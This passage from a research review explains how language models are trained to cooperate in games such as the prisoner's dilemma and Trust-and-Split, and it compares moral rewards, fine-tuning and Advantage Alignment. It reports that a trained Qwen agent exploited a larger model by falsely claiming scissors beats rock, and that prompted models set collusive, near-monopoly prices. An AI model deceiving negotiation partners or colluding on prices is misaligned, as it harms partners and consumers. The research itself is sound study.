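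Rewarding total points favours cooperation even with a partner that always defects. That partner then earns 4 points a round while the model earns 0. The penalty alone gives the model no reason to retaliate against a defector or to keep cooperating with one. Combining the penalty with the model's own points favours cooperation with cooperators and defection on defectors, provided ξ is above 1. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes earlier research in which ethical constraints also encouraged cooperation but could make models easier for selfish partners to exploit.

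Tennant and colleagues report that the models learned the intended moral strategies, even though the training prompt asked for the highest score. Further training with a moral reward could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy. Some of the strategies carried over to other two-player, two-action games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show that the moral principle itself had generalised. A stronger test would use a task with no payoff table, such as sharing a computing budget.

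### Training on worked examples

Lu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They first compared GPT-4o with people in sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. GPT-4o cooperated in 97 per cent of its first moves, and people in 30 per cent of theirs. As the payoffs changed, people's cooperation rate ranged from 18 to 43 per cent, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94 and 100 per cent.

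They then trained two versions of GPT-4o on the best strategies under two sets of preferences. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Its utility is

(1 − κ) × the payoff it expects + κ × the payoff if the other player used the same strategy,

where κ is the weight on the moral part. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose this agent is certain that its partner will defect in a single simultaneous round. Cooperating is worth (1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ, and defecting is worth 1. The agent therefore cooperates if κ is above 1/3, and the partner exploits it.

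Such an agent can protect itself if it sees its partner's move first. It can cooperate first, return cooperation and punish defection. If everyone used this strategy, nobody would ever have to punish, so the moral part of the agent's utility gives it no reason to leave a defection unpunished.

According to Lu and colleagues, the trained models followed their assigned preferences more consistently than the original GPT-4o. The training also affected the prices models set in a game between two competing sellers. With prompts that encouraged collusion, all the models set prices above the competitive level. The original GPT-4o set the highest prices, close to monopoly level, and the morally trained version set the lowest. With prompts that emphasised competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less.

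This is better evidence of generalisation than another small game would be, because the pricing task differs considerably from the training games. It also shows why more cooperation between agents should not always be the goal. The moral version cooperated less with its competitor than the original model did, so its customers would have paid less.

### Training that accounts for the partner's learning

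Piche and colleagues kept each agent's own payoff as its goal but changed how it learned. They adapted Advantage Alignment, one of the methods that take the partner's learning into account. A move's advantage is how much more a player earns after it than the player would earn on average. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a positive advantage for the agent, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds the partner's advantage, A₂, and instead uses

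A₁ + β × (the agent's recent total advantage) × A₂.

The number β sets the strength of the new term, and the recent total gives less weight to older rounds. Suppose that β is 1 and that a cooperative move leaves the agent 1 point below its average and its partner 2 points above its own average. If the agent's recent total is +1, the sum is −1 + 1 × 2 = 1, so training reinforces the move. If the recent total is −1, the sum is −3, so training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help its partner only when the match has been going well for itself.

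In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round with copies of themselves, compared with 1.0 when β was zero. They started by cooperating and stopped if the partner defected, so a constant defector gained an advantage only in the first round.

The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player receives a private hand in rock-paper-scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and average 27.5 points. If they always let the winner take everything, they average 50 points over many rounds, but each has to trust the other to do the same when the hands are reversed.

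Piche and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B agents trained on their own payoff, on the two players' total payoff, and with Advantage Alignment.

| First player trained with | Second player trained with | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Total payoff | Total payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Total payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
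| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Total payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the total payoff cooperated best with each other but were the easiest for a greedy agent to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. They were not entirely fair, since they took more than half of the points from partners trained on the total payoff.

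The averages also include two failed training runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 points in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum. A developer could run the training several times and discard the failures, as long as the tests included greedy partners as well as copies.

Piche and colleagues also tested exploitation by training new agents to maximise their own payoff against a fixed partner. A small Qwen agent learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. The Qwen agent sometimes falsely claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. When the fixed partner had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate instead.

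It is less clear how well the method generalises. The successful agents all used Qwen2.5 models and played the games they had trained on. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another open model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, although the finished agent does not need them. A developer has this access when training copies of an agent against each other, but not when training against a competitor's private agent.

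An agent trained to reciprocate can do so only if there are later rounds. Mediators and contracts are more promising for a single encounter, but the *CoopEval* results do not show whether they would still work against an agent trained to exploit them. Researchers could train such an agent against fixed partners under each mechanism and let it propose its own mediators and contracts. If the partners earned fewer points than they would under universal defection, the mechanism would have made them easier to exploit.
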